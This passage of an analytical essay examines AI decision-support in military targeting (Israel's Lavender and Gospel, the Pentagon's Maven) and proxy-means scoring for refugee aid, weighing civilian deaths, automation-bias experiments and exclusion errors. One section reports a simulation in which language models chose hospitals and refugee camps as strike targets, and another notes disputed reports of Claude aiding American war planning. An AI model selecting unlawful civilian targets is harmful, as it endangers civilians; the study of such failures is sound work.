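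Any limit on deaths also depends on the estimate of how many people an attack would kill. B. admitted that at first officers could not really tell who was at home. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data, apparently published by mistake, in the source code of the army's evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave population figures that matched a census taken ten years earlier. Journalists had described a system that tracked over a million phones to show which blocks had emptied, and officers told them they used it to decide where they could attack and with what weapons. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza by then. A family whose phones had run out of power would disappear from the map even if they had not left, so the system would tend to underestimate how many people an attack might kill.

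The choice of bomb affects how much harm a mistake does. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs on junior operatives, to save expensive ones, and that these usually destroyed the whole house. The IDF replies that unguided bombs are standard weapons worldwide, that onboard systems make their release precise, and that the clear majority of its munitions are guided. In December 2023, American intelligence had estimated the unguided share at about 45 percent. The officers' account and the army's can both be true, since the army's figure covers all strikes and the officers were describing attacks on junior operatives.

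The number of people who died this way is uncertain, partly because the officers disagree about the dates. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, and that tracking of everyone on its list began some weeks later. If the first officer is right, Lavender played a smaller part in the bombing than the others suggest.

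### The Gospel: proposing buildings

The army has been more open about the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew. On 2 November 2023 its spokesman said that the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". According to +972 Magazine's sources, the Gospel processes more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could, and recommends sites to attack, including the homes of suspected militants.

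*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, suggests a modest way a program might link a person to a place. The inputs might be satellite images of a building, data from a phone of interest, and reports from informers. The program links these records to the same address and flags it for the analyst as a place that may interest anyone interested in this man. In Gaza, the analysis adds, that place would probably be his family's home. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably uses the same learning method as Lavender, but has less information about the Gospel. The sources describe only one threshold, the limit on expected civilian deaths.

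A recommendation can be factually correct and still be a bad one. The program may be right that the man lives on the fourth floor, but people must still decide whether to bomb a building full of other families to kill him. People also decide what the program looks for. +972 Magazine's sources distinguished homes from "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings, which they said the army bombed mainly to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. By the army's own count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it attacked in the first five days were power targets. The army says it attacks only military targets. If the sources are right, better data would not have spared those buildings, because harming civilians was part of the purpose.

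Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to identify about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based system produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021. In the first 35 days of the later war, the army attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021 and between 103 and 122 a day in 2014. The Gospel didn't necessarily propose all of these targets, and a larger war would have involved more attacks even without it. But sources from earlier wars said that the air force had run out of worthwhile targets within weeks when it made 100 to 200 attacks a day. That shortage no longer limits the number of attacks if a system keeps adding targets to the list.

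A former intelligence officer said that a person looks at each target before the attack but need not spend much time on it. An officer from the army's target-production unit, which has hundreds of staff, said that they worked from a checklist and that superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. Judging staff this way gives a reviewer a reason, unrelated to the evidence, to approve targets. RUSI's analyst first argued that a model like the Gospel plays a limited role in targeting, but found that later reports on Lavender challenged many of the assumptions behind that view.

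### The Maven Smart System: many feeds on one screen

The Pentagon's Project Maven began with image recognition. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the casualty monitor Airwars, describes its two main parts. The first is a set of models that contractors trained to detect vehicles, people and other objects in drone video and other imagery. The second is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, which stepped in after Google left the project in 2018 following protests. The system shows the models' results on one screen with radar, satellite and text feeds, and staff can use it to follow an object, study someone's routine and plan an attack.

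Image recognition software usually gives each detection a confidence score, and somebody has to choose the minimum score for a detection to appear on the screen. When the software detects a truck, the score estimates only how likely the object is to be a truck. The officer who selects it as a target, or another program that compares it with other data, has to judge how likely the driver is to be a fighter.

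Accounts of this year's war in Iran conflict over whether Claude suggested targets to American planners or summarised documents and points of interest for them. A summary can also steer a decision. If Claude condenses 40 reports on a compound and omits the one that mentions a clinic, a planner may nominate the compound as a target without anyone having suggested it. An investigator judging a single attack would need the summary and the documents behind it.

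One earlier strike shows the difference between detecting an object and identifying a target. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. According to Shabibi, who draws on Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Project Maven, the project's software detected their vehicle after human observers had missed it, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm.

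The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results, as Shabibi (2026) also reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. If Manson's account is right, the software worked as its makers intended, and an accuracy test would have counted the detection as a success because there was a vehicle. The mistake was treating the vehicle as hostile, and how the commander reached that conclusion matters more than how the software found the vehicle. But without the detection, he might never have considered the vehicle at all.

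### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at a base used by American special forces. The official who led its integration told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars of the time. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's November article.

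Civilian deaths per strike therefore rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher toll per strike. That toll rose mainly because strikes harmed civilians more often. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians grew from about one in seven to more than one in five, or from roughly nine strikes to at least 31. These harmful strikes killed between two and three civilians each, on average, in both periods.

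These figures cannot show that Maven was the cause. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, President Obama's policy had required, among other things, near certainty that strikes there would not kill or injure civilians. That change alone would lead to more and riskier strikes. The new rules covered all of the second period but only the end of the first, so comparing the two periods measures the combined effect of the new rules and the new software. Separating their effects would require knowing which strikes used Maven, which the Pentagon rarely discloses. Shabibi himself says that other factors contributed, and considers it almost impossible to establish AI's role across enough cases.

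The counts are also uncertain, because they are minimums and include so few deaths that one badly misjudged strike could change the rate. Sources also disagree widely on the total. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamame?"), citing the Guardian, reports that US Africa Command has confirmed six civilian deaths in all its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170 in 103 suspected incidents.

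### Could such systems reduce civilian harm?

Software might save civilians by comparing every proposed target with the no-strike list, detecting that a family has returned to a house, or finding a fighter's position outside town so that forces don't have to bomb his home. It also doesn't get tired or angry. B., who criticised much of what he had taken part in, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Israeli officials claim that the Gospel allows precision strikes with minimal damage to non-combatants.

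B.'s point about anger applies to the scoring, but people set the threshold, the definition of an operative and the limit on civilian deaths, and those people had lived through the same attack as the soldier he distrusted. Another officer, D., thought the policy on civilian deaths had an element of revenge in it. If revenge influenced the limit, using a program to score people does not remove that influence.

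Opinio Juris and RUSI both see a possible benefit in these systems, but they make it depend on the work people do after the program produces its list. Opinio Juris accepts that Lavender and the Gospel might be a useful starting point if the army employed enough analysts to investigate each of the 37,000 people and each recommended location. RUSI sees potential for AI to refine targeting, but finds that the army in Gaza used it more for speed than for accuracy.

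Testing the claim would require comparing the software with analysts working by hand on the same files, since an error rate of 10 percent could be better or worse than theirs. In the field, researchers would have to compare strikes planned with and without the software in the same war, under the same rules. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but his figures don't rule it out, since deaths per strike might have risen further without it.

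Even if a program is proven to be more accurate, it might not reduce deaths. If analysts propose 100 targets and get 10 wrong, and a program proposes 1,000 and gets 50 wrong, the error rate halves but the number of wrong targets rises fivefold. The result depends on whether commanders use the time they save to check targets or to carry out more attacks. B. said that in Gaza his superiors kept shouting for more targets.

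## Whether human review catches the system's errors

Even an accurate program puts some wrong names on its list, and the case for decision support depends on a person noticing them. Researchers test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers, many of whom followed it. Two recent experiments with military participants found less blind acceptance than the officers' accounts from Gaza suggest.

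### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Acting on wrong advice is an error of commission, such as when a reviewer approves a house as a target after the program wrongly linked it to a fighter. An error of omission is a failure to act because no alert appeared, such as when an analyst overlooks a clinic in the footage because the software did not mark it.

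Relying on a program can also be justified. Suppose a program classifies 95 percent of files correctly, a reviewer working alone classifies 80 percent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the program will be right about 83 percent of the time, so following it is the reviewer's better choice unless new evidence turns up. Trusting the program more than its record supports is bias. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

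People have died both when operators relied on a system's wrong output and when they rejected its correct output. In 2003, American Patriot missiles killed three airmen on their own side in two accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these partly to an error in the automated identification and partly to the established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected its output.

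A reviewer who approves everything on orders is not showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues argue that if procedures tell staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers responsible for the procedures are at fault. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they also write that early reports of Lavender's reviewers having only seconds for each decision were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. But B.'s account of spending 20 seconds on each name is first-hand, and commanders could have both accepted a low confidence level and allowed hurried checks.

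### Experiments with volunteers

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

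Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, these figures include changes made on both right and wrong advice. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so much of this switching may have been sensible.

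Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments using a simulated drone operation, the first with 135 participants in a laboratory and the second with 423 online. To make the stakes more vivid, they reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

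| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Twelve rounds gave participants little evidence that the robot was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have been expected to work it out. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and participants could think as long as they liked. But a participant who is right 72 percent of the time would disagree in about four of 12 rounds with a robot that is right 90 percent of the time, and in about six with a robot that is guessing. Few people would notice that difference without feedback.

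Participants also could not check the robot's answer, because the symbol was gone. The researchers say their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. A reviewer with live footage of a house is much better placed to check a system's answer than these volunteers were, but one who sees only a score and a summary is closer to their position. Extra time would help that reviewer as little as it helped the volunteers.

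### Cadets and serving personnel

Later research by Horowitz and Kahn gives reason to expect military personnel and the public to identify aircraft differently. They had originally argued that there was no such reason, so the public could stand in for military personnel. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the original study's identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in that study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

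The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of the rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0 percent. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores. These figures still understate the effect of bad advice, because they include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 percent. If they did as well in the test, cadets gave up a right answer about one time in ten when the AI contradicted it, and the public about one time in three.

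The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and concludes that people refuse good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The published counts make these figures hard to interpret. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer. Since cadets were usually right, such rounds could make up most of those counted as rejections.

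The participants were also cadets, about 23 years old on average, rather than experienced officers. They took part for a small amount of course credit, with no superior demanding more targets. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with non-commissioned and mid-career officers. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions, but stated trust doesn't show whether an officer would catch an error.

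Another study came closer to real conditions by testing 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of a targeting system in military use. *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes the study's abstract. It reports strong algorithm aversion, contrary to the usual fear of overreliance, and the aversion was especially strong when the expected collateral damage was high.

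That result is hard to reconcile with B.'s description of himself as a stamp of approval, though participants in an experiment do not face the pressure he described. But refusing a strike that would kill many civilians is a mistake only if the target is genuine and the strike would be lawful. Otherwise, the soldier may be applying the rule on proportionality. A high refusal rate shows that people aren't approving everything, but review works only if they refuse the targets the system got wrong.

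None of these experiments involved aid staff. An aid officer can often telephone a household and may have days to decide, which should make errors easier to catch than in a ten-second test. But the officer may never see the families whom the system left out. Kahn and colleagues could not test for such omissions because their participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. A fair test would give aid staff the files of households that researchers had already visited, with false scores in some files and other needy families left off the list.

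### When the adviser is a language model

Reviewers may also have to catch bad advice from large language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how often such models choose unlawful targets in a simulated air war. It covered 90 simulations, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, a single model played all six invented countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions on the menu were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

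| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian target | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Drinkall also assigned each civilian and dual-use target a death toll, based on past attacks of the same kind. The average toll of the chosen targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

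The share of simulations with a civilian target makes the behaviour look more common than it was. In each simulation, six countries take three actions in each of 14 turns, making 252 choices. A player picking at random from the menu would strike about 42 civilian targets, while LLaMA-3.1, which had the worst results, struck between three and four. But no armed force could accept a planner that selected a hospital as a target once in 252 decisions. Rare errors may also be the hardest to catch. Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies.

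The simulation provides limited evidence about deployed systems. Drinkall concedes that offering a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. He tested general-purpose models that nobody had adapted for military use, without a commander, a lawyer or a no-strike list to stop them. A buyer can use his results to compare those models under identical conditions, but not to predict how often a staff officer using a different model to summarise intelligence would see a bad recommendation.

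### Remedies and what they cost in time

The unit of ten reviewers described earlier has 7,200 minutes in a shift and spends 12 of them on each of 600 files, which leaves no spare time. Any remedy therefore means reviewing fewer files, spending less time on each, or adding staff. The durations in the table are invented, but they show how much the remedies differ in the time they take.

| Remedy | Assumption | Reviewers' time |
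|---|---|---|
| Explanations | One minute to read each | 600 minutes a shift |
| Confidence figures | Staff check 300 files by hand to measure accuracy | 3,600 minutes for each threshold |
| Training | One 12-hour day per reviewer | 7,200 minutes, once |
| Second source | Another 12 minutes per file | 7,200 minutes a shift |
| Enforced delay | One minute before each approval | 600 minutes a shift |
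| Planted errors | Two false files per reviewer per shift | 240 minutes a shift |

In the Israeli study, explanations of the system's recommendations reduced algorithm aversion and led personnel to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis covering fields including medicine, journalism and defence, warns that detailed explanations can overload people and so encourage automation bias. An explanation is most useful to a reviewer who has information the program lacks. Suppose the explanation for a man's high score is that he changed phones and addresses. A reviewer who knows that his family has fled three times can discount the score, but if the reviewer doesn't know this, the explanation may make a false positive look well supported.

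West Point cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while a comparison group from the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated. But the cadets were responding to a description that, in the experiment, had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. In a real unit, their responsiveness would help only if someone had measured the program's accuracy on similar files, and the accuracy would have to be measured again whenever commanders lowered the threshold.

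The case for training rests mainly on the difference between cadets and the public. The difference persisted after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, and took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more familiar. The researchers say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with some background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none, which suggests that a short introductory course could even worsen overreliance.

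Indirect evidence suggests that reviewers catch more errors when they have a second, independent source. Holbrook's volunteers had nothing to check the system's advice against and usually gave in. Kahn's participants could compare the aircraft with a guide and resisted more often, although differences in the people and the tasks may explain part of the gap. If two reviewers each catch 60 percent of false files and their misses are independent, together they catch 84 percent. They catch fewer if both rely on the same phone records, or if the program has shaped how both of them think. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it.

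A contrary opinion can also sway people without improving their judgment. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work with a robot or a human adviser for three months, then asked them to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' in a fictional war. After advice to minimise total deaths, even at civilians' expense, 30 cadets changed their answer. When the same adviser then urged them to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed it again. The robot and the human had about the same influence. The dilemma had no right answer, and the study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they were asked again. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing considerations together, which would keep the last piece of advice from having the most influence.

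Enforced delay belongs to a group of methods called cognitive forcing, which make people think before they accept an answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such methods reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cautions that many remedies for overreliance depend on users knowing their own limits. In the drone experiments, people had already committed to an answer and had unlimited time, yet most reversed it when the robot disagreed. A delay is therefore unlikely to help a reviewer who has nothing to check. For a unit with 6,000 files and 72 seconds for each, a one-minute wait would also leave only 12 seconds per file for everything else.

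Withholding the program's answer while the reviewer works may be more effective. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 difficult questions, 76 of which the AI model had answered wrongly. Showing people the model's two best answers helped them considerably where the model was right, but made no meaningful difference where it was wrong. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. A targeting unit could ask the reviewer to identify who lives at an address and what the footage shows before revealing the score. An aid office could ask the reviewer to identify who in a household earns money before revealing that the household was refused aid under the formula.

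Planting errors, the method used to compare Ana and Ben, may also keep reviewers alert if people do check more when a machine's accuracy varies. The experiments described here didn't test that. The method gives only a rough measurement. Ana caught 18 of 20 errors, but her true catch rate could be anywhere between about 70 and 97 percent. The test also needs some files that staff have confirmed as correct, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

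The US military's procedure for acquiring software does not require a test of whether human reviewers catch a system's errors. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the procedure has no fixed mechanism for verifying, before a targeting program moves from planning to execution, that human oversight of it is technically possible. Inspectors could add a trial with planted errors once there is a working version, but they would have to run it at the pace the unit will face in war, because a reviewer who catches 18 of 20 errors with 12 minutes for each file may catch far fewer with 72 seconds.

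## How aid eligibility is scored, and who is missed

An aid officer who reviews a refused household usually starts with a score from someone else's formula. In many refugee programmes and national welfare schemes, the formula is a proxy means test, which estimates what a household consumes from traits such as its size and housing. Forty countries use such tests, according to a 2020 World Bank count cited in 2023 by The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. Agencies rely on estimates because income is hard to observe. *The Welfare of Syrian Refugees* (Verme, Gigliarano and colleagues, 2016), a joint World Bank and UNHCR study, found that many refugee households in Jordan reported no income at all, although they were plainly spending something.

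### From survey to score

A proxy means test takes four steps:

1. Staff survey a random sample of households in detail, recording what each one consumes along with traits that a visitor can see or a register already holds.
2. Analysts run a regression, a statistical procedure that gives each trait a weight, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the consumption measured in the survey.
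3. They apply those weights to every registered household, including the great majority that nobody surveyed.
4. They rank all the households by predicted consumption, and those below the threshold receive aid.

The usual formula is:

ln(c) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

Here c is consumption per person, each x is a trait, each b is that trait's weight, and e is whatever the traits don't explain. Analysts use the logarithm of consumption so that each trait raises or lowers consumption by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. The score leaves out e, which is unknown for households outside the survey.

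The table shows how an invented family of seven would score under invented weights. The family includes two children under five and rents a concrete flat with piped water. The father has a job.

| Trait | Weight | This family | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 4.80 | | 4.80 |
| Each member after the first | −0.12 | 6 | −0.72 |
| Each child under five | −0.08 | 2 | −0.16 |
| Concrete dwelling | +0.20 | yes | +0.20 |
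| Piped water | +0.10 | yes | +0.10 |
| An adult in paid work | +0.18 | yes | +0.18 |
| Score | | | 4.40 |

A score of 4.40 corresponds to about $81 per person per month. If the threshold is $70, the agency refuses the family. The traits are realistic, since Verme and colleagues found that family size and housing best predicted poverty among Syrian refugees.

The family may be poorer than its score. The formula doesn't account for a sick child or a debt to the landlord, so every household with the same six entries gets the same score of $81. Suppose the predictions are typically off by 0.4 on the logarithmic scale. Then about two-thirds of the households with this score live on between $55 and $121 per person, and roughly 35 percent are below the threshold. The agency refuses them all, even though it has calculated their scores correctly.

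WFP followed much the same steps in a 2011 programme for Colombian refugees and poor Ecuadorians in northern Ecuador. According to *The way to a man’s heart is through his stomach*, a study of how the aid affected violence between partners, staff surveyed every household in the chosen neighbourhoods, ranked them with a proxy means test and set the cut-off where the budget ran out.

### Why a score goes stale

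If the father loses his job, the family's score should fall to 4.22, or $68 per person, which would make it eligible. If fighting then drives the family from the flat into a tent, it also loses the concrete walls and piped water, and the prediction should fall to $50. But the family will stay at $81 in the register until someone visits or the parents manage to report the change. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told The Star that such algorithms capture only "a static picture" of people's circumstances.

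Correcting the family's entry is not enough if the weights are also out of date. The weights reflect how traits and consumption were related at the time of the survey. A teaching diploma may go with a comfortable income in a teacher's own country but add very little income in a country that bars refugees from teaching. The Star reported that aid programmes in Lebanon and Yemen were using census data more than ten years old, which in Yemen means data from before the war.

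Analysts can refit the formula to a new survey. Gunnemann (2020), in *PMT Based Targeting in Burkina Faso*, found that a model built on a 2014 survey identified the poor better than a national welfare programme's formula, whose weights came from 2009 data. Hoogeveen and Obi (2024), in *A Triple Win*, describe a new proxy means test for Syrian refugees in Jordan, which analysts built from a 2021 survey to compare with a model from 2014. A refugee household's circumstances can change a lot in seven years, but large surveys are expensive to repeat.

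### What an error rate has to be compared with

If 400 of 1,000 households are poor and an agency can serve 400, an exclusion error of 58 percent leaves out 232 poor households. Choosing 400 households at random would leave out 240 on average, so surveying and scoring reach only eight more poor households than a lottery would.

The same 58 percent can also be a good or terrible result, depending on the programme's coverage (the share of all households it serves).

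| Households served | Poor left out at 58% | Poor left out by a lottery | Poor left out by a perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 232 | 320 | 200 |
| 400 | 232 | 240 | 0 |
| 700 | 232 | 120 | 0 |

If an agency serves 200 households and misses 232 poor ones, it has chosen well, since 168 of its 200 recipients are poor and even a perfect list would miss 200. If it serves 700 and still misses 232, it would do far better with a lottery. The improvement that WFP and UNHCR measured in Malawi needs the same caution, because a longer list of ways to qualify admits more people, and that alone would have produced part of the gain.

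### The 58 percent from Jordan

The best-known error rate in refugee aid comes from Jordan. UNHCR's *Vulnerability Assessment Framework* (2015) describes a system that ranks each refugee household using data that staff collect on home visits. UNHCR and WFP had made 50,000 of these visits by June of that year. The framework is still in use, with a seventh survey round in 2025. Development Pathways' *Targeting humanitarian aid* (2018), a critical article from a social policy consultancy, cites a World Bank assessment that found exclusion errors of 58 percent, meaning that the framework left out 58 percent of poor households. The article doesn't say what share of all households received aid. A lottery that served 42 percent of households would also leave out 58 percent of the poor, so the framework did better than chance if it served fewer than 42 percent and worse if it served more.

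The 58 percent figure probably doesn't describe who actually received cash. According to a UNHCR evaluation, just over 136,000 Syrian refugees in Jordan received the agency's cash in 2016, about a fifth of the roughly 660,000 registered there in 2023. If seven in ten were poor, as in 2014, cash for that many people would have missed about 70 percent of the poor even if every recipient was poor. The 58 percent more likely comes from a trial of the framework at a more generous threshold, or from a narrower definition of poverty.

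Verme and colleagues give enough detail for a proper comparison, but they studied an earlier system. They used home visits from 2013 and 2014 to examine UNHCR's cash decisions for refugees outside camps. At the time, UNHCR selected people by reported income and signs of vulnerability, without a proxy means test. The researchers counted a case (people registered together) as poor if it spent less than 50 Jordanian dinars per person per month, and 69.2 percent of cases did. They also built their own formula to predict poverty from household traits. The last four rows of the table are calculated from the totals in the book.

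| | UNHCR's decisions | The researchers' formula |
|---|---|---|
| Poor cases reached | 52% | 80.5% |
| All cases approved | 44.5% (as reported) | about 62% |
| Poor cases left out by a lottery of that size | 55.5% | 38% |
| Poor cases left out by a perfect selection of that size | 36% | 10% |
| Recipients who are not poor | 19% | 10.5% |

UNHCR left out 48 percent of poor cases, about 8 percentage points fewer than a lottery would have. The formula would have left out 19.5 percent, but it also approved many more cases, so a direct comparison overstates its advantage. The formula still does better when each is compared with a lottery of the same size. It closes about two-thirds of the gap between a lottery and a perfect selection, while UNHCR's decisions closed less than two-fifths. The book reports a much higher "leakage" of 27.4 percent for UNHCR's decisions. It defines leakage as the share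 of recipients who are not poor, but its totals fit only if the figure is the share of non-poor cases that got cash.

The formula's advantage may be overstated because the researchers measured its accuracy on the same home visits they had used to build it, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it will be on new households. Their measure of spending also covered only 10 to 14 items, so some of the households it classified as poor may not have been.

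They also object to calling UNHCR's results errors, since the agency had chosen to count vulnerability as well as money. When they added the agency's vulnerability criteria to their formula, the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen poor case as poorer than a randomly chosen non-poor one fell from 88 to 79 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. This drop is a good argument against the criteria if need means low spending, but a weak one if an agency also wants to help a woman in danger from a relative, whose household may spend as much as its neighbours do.

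These rates leave out people who are not on the register. Assaad, Boustati and Jamkar (2022) used a 2016 national survey that included unregistered refugees. In that survey, 77 percent of Syrian refugee households received some form of aid, but 37 percent of those who were poor by a measure that covers more than money received none. Outside the camps, the researchers linked exclusion to a lack of registration. A better formula would not have helped unregistered families, because nobody would have scored them.

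### Burkina Faso: a formula and its delivery

The evaluation that critics most often cite alongside Jordan's comes from a city at peace. *Responding to high food prices*, by Ouattara and Sandström, recounts that WFP started a food voucher programme in Burkina Faso's two main cities in February 2009 because high prices had left many people unable to afford food. In the capital, Ouagadougou, staff chose the poorest districts, which had about 90,000 households, and used a proxy means test to select 25,000 of those households.

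Fortin, Conte and colleagues (2015) measured how well the vouchers reached vulnerable households, using an index on which a random distribution scores about 1. The programme scored 0.84 within the chosen districts. Development Pathways treats this as a failure of the proxy means test, but the researchers calculated that if the vouchers had gone only to households on the list, the score would have been 1.18 within those districts and 2.61 for the whole city.

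The formula therefore performed slightly better than a lottery, but giving vouchers to households outside the list eliminated this advantage. Most of the gain came from choosing the right districts, which did not require scoring households.

### Lebanon: scoring refugees without visiting them

A conventional proxy means test needs someone to visit every household and note its walls, taps and possessions. *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* (Altindag, O'Connell and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that avoids these visits by predicting what Syrian refugees in Lebanon spend from information that aid agencies already collected routinely. The researchers built the model using a nationally representative survey of refugees' spending, and agencies used it to direct more than $300 million of aid a year. Its accuracy compared favourably with that of the conventional test. It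 also held up on a new random sample gathered after the researchers had fixed the weights, which is a stricter check than the Jordanian formula had to pass.

When almost everyone is poor, even a good prediction can do little to reduce the exclusion error. *The short-lived effects of unconditional cash transfers to refugees* (Altındağ and O'Connell, 2023) reports that Lebanon hosts about 1.5 million Syrian refugees, and that about 55,000 households a year received $175 in cash each month during the study. At five people per household, that is roughly 18 percent of the refugees. *The hidden costs of opaque targeting* (de Soye and Saghir, 2026) cites a 2022 evaluation in which about 90 percent of refugee households counted as severely vulnerable.

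In the village of 1,000 households, those two shares mean that 900 households are poor and 180 can receive aid. A perfect selection would leave out 720 of the poor households (80%), and a lottery would leave out 738 on average (82%), so even the best formula can reduce the exclusion error by only two percentage points compared with a lottery. A formula might still find the very poorest among the 900, which matters a great deal to them, but it has to separate households whose predictions lie close together. If the predictions typically miss by a third or more, a family at $69 is practically indistinguishable from one at $71.

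### Reading poverty from phone records

When the Covid-19 pandemic began in 2020, Togo's government had no comprehensive register of poor households. Its cash programme, Novissi, paid people through their mobile phones. Aiken and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, also used phone data to choose recipients. They surveyed a sample of subscribers to learn who was poor, matched the answers to those subscribers' phone-use records, and trained a model to predict poverty for subscribers they had not surveyed.

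The procedure resembles a proxy means test, but it uses people's calling habits instead of household traits such as walls and taps, so nobody has to visit their homes. Because the model uses hundreds of traits, an official cannot redo the calculation by hand to explain a refusal.

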